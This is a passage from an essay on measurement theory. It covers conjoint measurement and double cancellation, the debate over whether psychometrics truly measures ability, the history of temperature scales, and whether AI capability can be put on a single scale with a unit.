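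Finally, two people can work together, but real collaboration does not behave like addition. The sum of two quantities has to be greater than either one, yet two people who discuss a problem sometimes settle on a worse answer than the better of the two would have given alone. How much a partner contributes also depends on the other person. A second chemist may add less to a chemist's work than an equally able physicist would.

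### Finding equal steps from order alone

Some quantities cannot be joined in this way. Mixing two buckets of water at 20 degrees does not make water at 40 degrees. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that we can sometimes find equal steps without joining anything, by observing how two quantities affect a third. They called this additive conjoint measurement. One example is the effect of temperature and pressure on the volume of a gas. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) gives another example, the effect of mass and velocity on momentum.

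For a mental test, the two quantities could be the person's ability and the question's easiness. Their joint effect is the chance of a right answer. Here are invented results for three groups of pupils.

| Group | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Middle scorers | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| High scorers | 70% | 75% | 90% |

The order is consistent, since every group does better on easier questions and higher groups do better on every question. Suppose the chance of success depends on ability plus easiness and always rises with their total.

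1. Low scorers do better on the medium question (40%) than middle scorers do on the hard one (30%). The step from hard to medium must therefore be larger than the step in ability from low to middle.
2. Middle scorers do better on the easy question (80%) than high scorers do on the medium one (75%). The step from medium to easy must therefore be larger than the step in ability from middle to high.
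3. Together, the two steps in easiness must be larger than the two steps in ability. Low scorers should therefore do better on the easy question than high scorers do on the hard one.

They do not, since the figures are 60% and 70%. No numbers for ability and easiness can be added to produce this table, whatever curve relates the totals to the chances of success. If the high scorers had got 55% on the hard question, the table would have passed. This test is called double cancellation because the middle group and the medium question cancel out of the sum. Larger tables allow more tests of the same kind.

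All three comparisons are between a weaker group answering an easier question and a stronger group answering a harder one. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, explains why only such comparisons are informative. If the stronger group also has the easier question, its better performance follows from the order of the groups and questions alone, so the result gives no information about the size of the steps.

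Even a table that passed every test would not settle the choice between doublings and equal steps. The volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature in kelvin divided by its pressure. If we knew only the order of the volumes, we could equally well use the temperature, which multiplies the volume, or its logarithm, which adds to the logarithm of the volume. We can choose between them because volume has its own scale, on which two one-litre containers hold two litres. Success rates on a test give us no similar way to add up ability.

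### Whether Rasch models pass

If the Rasch model is exactly true, the true probabilities of success must pass every cancellation test, because the model subtracts difficulty from ability. In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) accept the view that the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement.

Critics object that the model assumes an additive structure, which conjoint measurement is supposed to test. Test makers usually check how well the model fits the answers overall. *Measurement Theory*, a textbook chapter, notes that this fit can be very good even when the answers violate the conjoint conditions. The critics are right that good fit is not enough, but the conditions can still be tested separately.

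Doing so is difficult because researchers see only right and wrong answers, not the true probabilities of success, so a violation in a table like the one above might be due to chance. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) tested an improved statistical method that accounts for such chance violations. In simulations, the method could distinguish answers generated by a Rasch model from those generated by a model without additive steps.

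A 2026 study by Degobi and colleagues, described in *Measurement Theory*, compared three models of the same answers. The first assumed only an order, the second also assumed additive steps, and the third, the Rasch model, also assumed a fixed curve. When the researchers simulated answers from a Rasch model, the order-only model still scored best on some statistical criteria for some of the longer right-or-wrong tests. For 4,639 people's real answers to 45 language questions from a national exam in Brazil, the order-only model scored best on three criteria and the Rasch model on the fourth. This method therefore cannot yet reliably show whether a real test has equal steps.

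### Michell's charge of pathological science

Michell argues that psychologists should have faced this question before they claimed to measure anything. The levels of a quantity must be ordered, and they must also combine by addition, so that one level can be exactly two or three times another. Whether intelligence has this structure is an empirical question. Michell says psychologists have assumed that it does without seriously testing the assumption, and mostly without noticing that they were making it. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, he calls this a pathology of science.

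He suggests two motives. Early psychologists wanted their field to count as a science, which in the nineteenth century seemed to require measurement. Later ones had to compete for research money with sciences that did measure things. *Thorndike's Credo* traces the assumption to a principle Thorndike stated in 1918: "All that exists, exists in some amount and can be measured".

Michell would consider even a successful cancellation test second best to a psychological theory that explains what makes one question require exactly twice the ability of another. Existing theories, such as Jean Piaget's account of how children's thinking develops, can explain why one question is harder than another, but not how many times harder. The C-test comes closer than most tests to providing such an explanation because it defines what makes one series twice as difficult as another, but it does not show that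 solving the harder series takes twice the ability.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. The Rasch model combines the assumption that ability is a quantity with others, such as the shape of the curve, and researchers often reject the whole model because it does not fit. They add that ability could be a quantity even if test results failed the cancellation tests. For example, very intelligent people might get a badly written question wrong because they look for a more complicated answer, and the failure would then reflect a flaw in the question.

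In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell answers that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models. His stronger point seems to be that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already takes to be true. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that a poor fit could have many causes, but if researchers always attribute it to the curve or the questions, they never test the assumption that the attribute is quantitative.

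A more pragmatic defence is that a scale is justified if it is useful. The psychologist Susan Embretson concedes that traits like ability have "no natural metric", but points out that equal intervals on a Rasch scale always represent the same change in the log-odds of success. Stevens also thought that scientists should choose scales for their usefulness. His ratio scales for sounds led to the simple rule that loudness equals volume (how large a sound seems) times density. Michell objects that usefulness does not make a factual claim true.

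This defence justifies using a scale to predict test results, and it gives "+1" a constant meaning in log-odds, but not saying that intelligence itself rose by the same amount each year. Different scales can also be useful for different purposes. A forecaster may prefer the logarithm of a time horizon because it rises steadily, while a manager deciding which jobs to hand over may prefer hours.

### The lesson of the thermometer

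Lewis thinks a measure of capability must meet two conditions. The score must faithfully measure the skill tested, and that skill must be almost the same as the capability we care about. Sprint times meet both conditions, but football ability is harder to measure. Although Zinedine Zidane was far better than a typical professional, he did not run ten times as fast or kick ten times as hard, and there is no unit for how much better he was. In Lewis's view, current measures of AI give only a rough indication of capability.

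Lewis still allows some judgments about amounts. We can be sure that the happiness of a childhood is not proportional to the price of the birthday presents. We can also compare some gaps. The United States is less democratic than Iceland, but the gap between them is much smaller than the one between the United States and North Korea. Such judgments rule out absurd scales but are too rough to establish a unit.

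Temperature measurement once faced a similar problem. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer marked to agree at two fixed points still disagree in between, because the liquids expand differently. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expanded more evenly until people chose one as the standard. *Inventing Temperature*, by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how theories and instruments gradually improved each other until temperature had a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid. *Heating up the measurement debate* (2016) draws lessons for psychology from the same history.

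The theory of heat engines made this possible. A perfect engine takes in heat at a high temperature and gives off some of it at a lower one. If it takes in 100 joules and gives off 50, the higher temperature is by definition twice the lower one, whatever the engine is made of.

Even this theory left a choice between ratios and equal steps. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale on which a given amount of heat would do the same work in falling by one degree, wherever it started. That scale is the logarithm of the kelvin scale, so absolute zero is infinitely far down. He later adopted the ratio scale that now bears his name, which agreed closely with the gas thermometers already in use. A commenter on Lewis's essay similarly argues that kelvin is not obviously the correct scale, since cooling something by one degree is so much harder near absolute zero.

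The kelvin scale is more than a convention, because the same number appears in the laws of gases, engines and radiation. A theory of intelligence could support a unit in a similar way, for example by using a single number for each agent to predict its success on new problems, the time it needs and how much a partner would help. If the predictions were simple on one scale and complicated on its logarithm, we would have a reason to prefer the first.

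Lewis sees some grounds for hope. AI systems do not get tired, and researchers can reset them or remove parts of them to see what changes. The regular relationship between computation and prediction error might be the start of a theory. But early thermometers gave nearly the same readings, while measures of AI conflict even on whether progress is steady or exponential. We also have no fixed points for intelligence like the freezing and boiling points of water. For now, the comparison with temperature shows that a unit is possible in principle, but gives little reason to expect one soon.

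### One dimension or many

A single scale also requires intelligence to vary along a single dimension. People's scores on different cognitive tests correlate, which is the basis for g and makes a single dimension a reasonable approximation. Language models' scores show a similar pattern across benchmarks. Lewis says this is because human brains are similar to one another, and so are language models. If we gave IQ tests to language models and AI benchmarks to people, the correlations would be much weaker. Lewis also compares humans with bats, noting that humans are much better at seeing but much worse at echolocation.

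Romero and colleagues keep their 18 scales separate, and report that, relative to people, current AI systems rank higher on knowledge than on the other dimensions. Even if each dimension had a perfect ratio scale, we would still need a rule for combining the scores. Suppose an AI system scores 4 for knowledge and 1 for planning, while a person scores 2 for each. If we add the scores, the system scores higher, 5 to 4. If we multiply them, the two tie at 4. If we count only the weaker ability, the person scores higher, 2 to 1.

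One box can be longer than another but narrower, so comparing their sizes raises the same problem. We can multiply length, width and height to find how much sand a box holds, but we need the separate measurements to tell whether it will fit through a door. We know of no general rule for how much planning makes up for a lack of knowledge, and the answer probably differs between writing an encyclopedia and escaping from a burning building.
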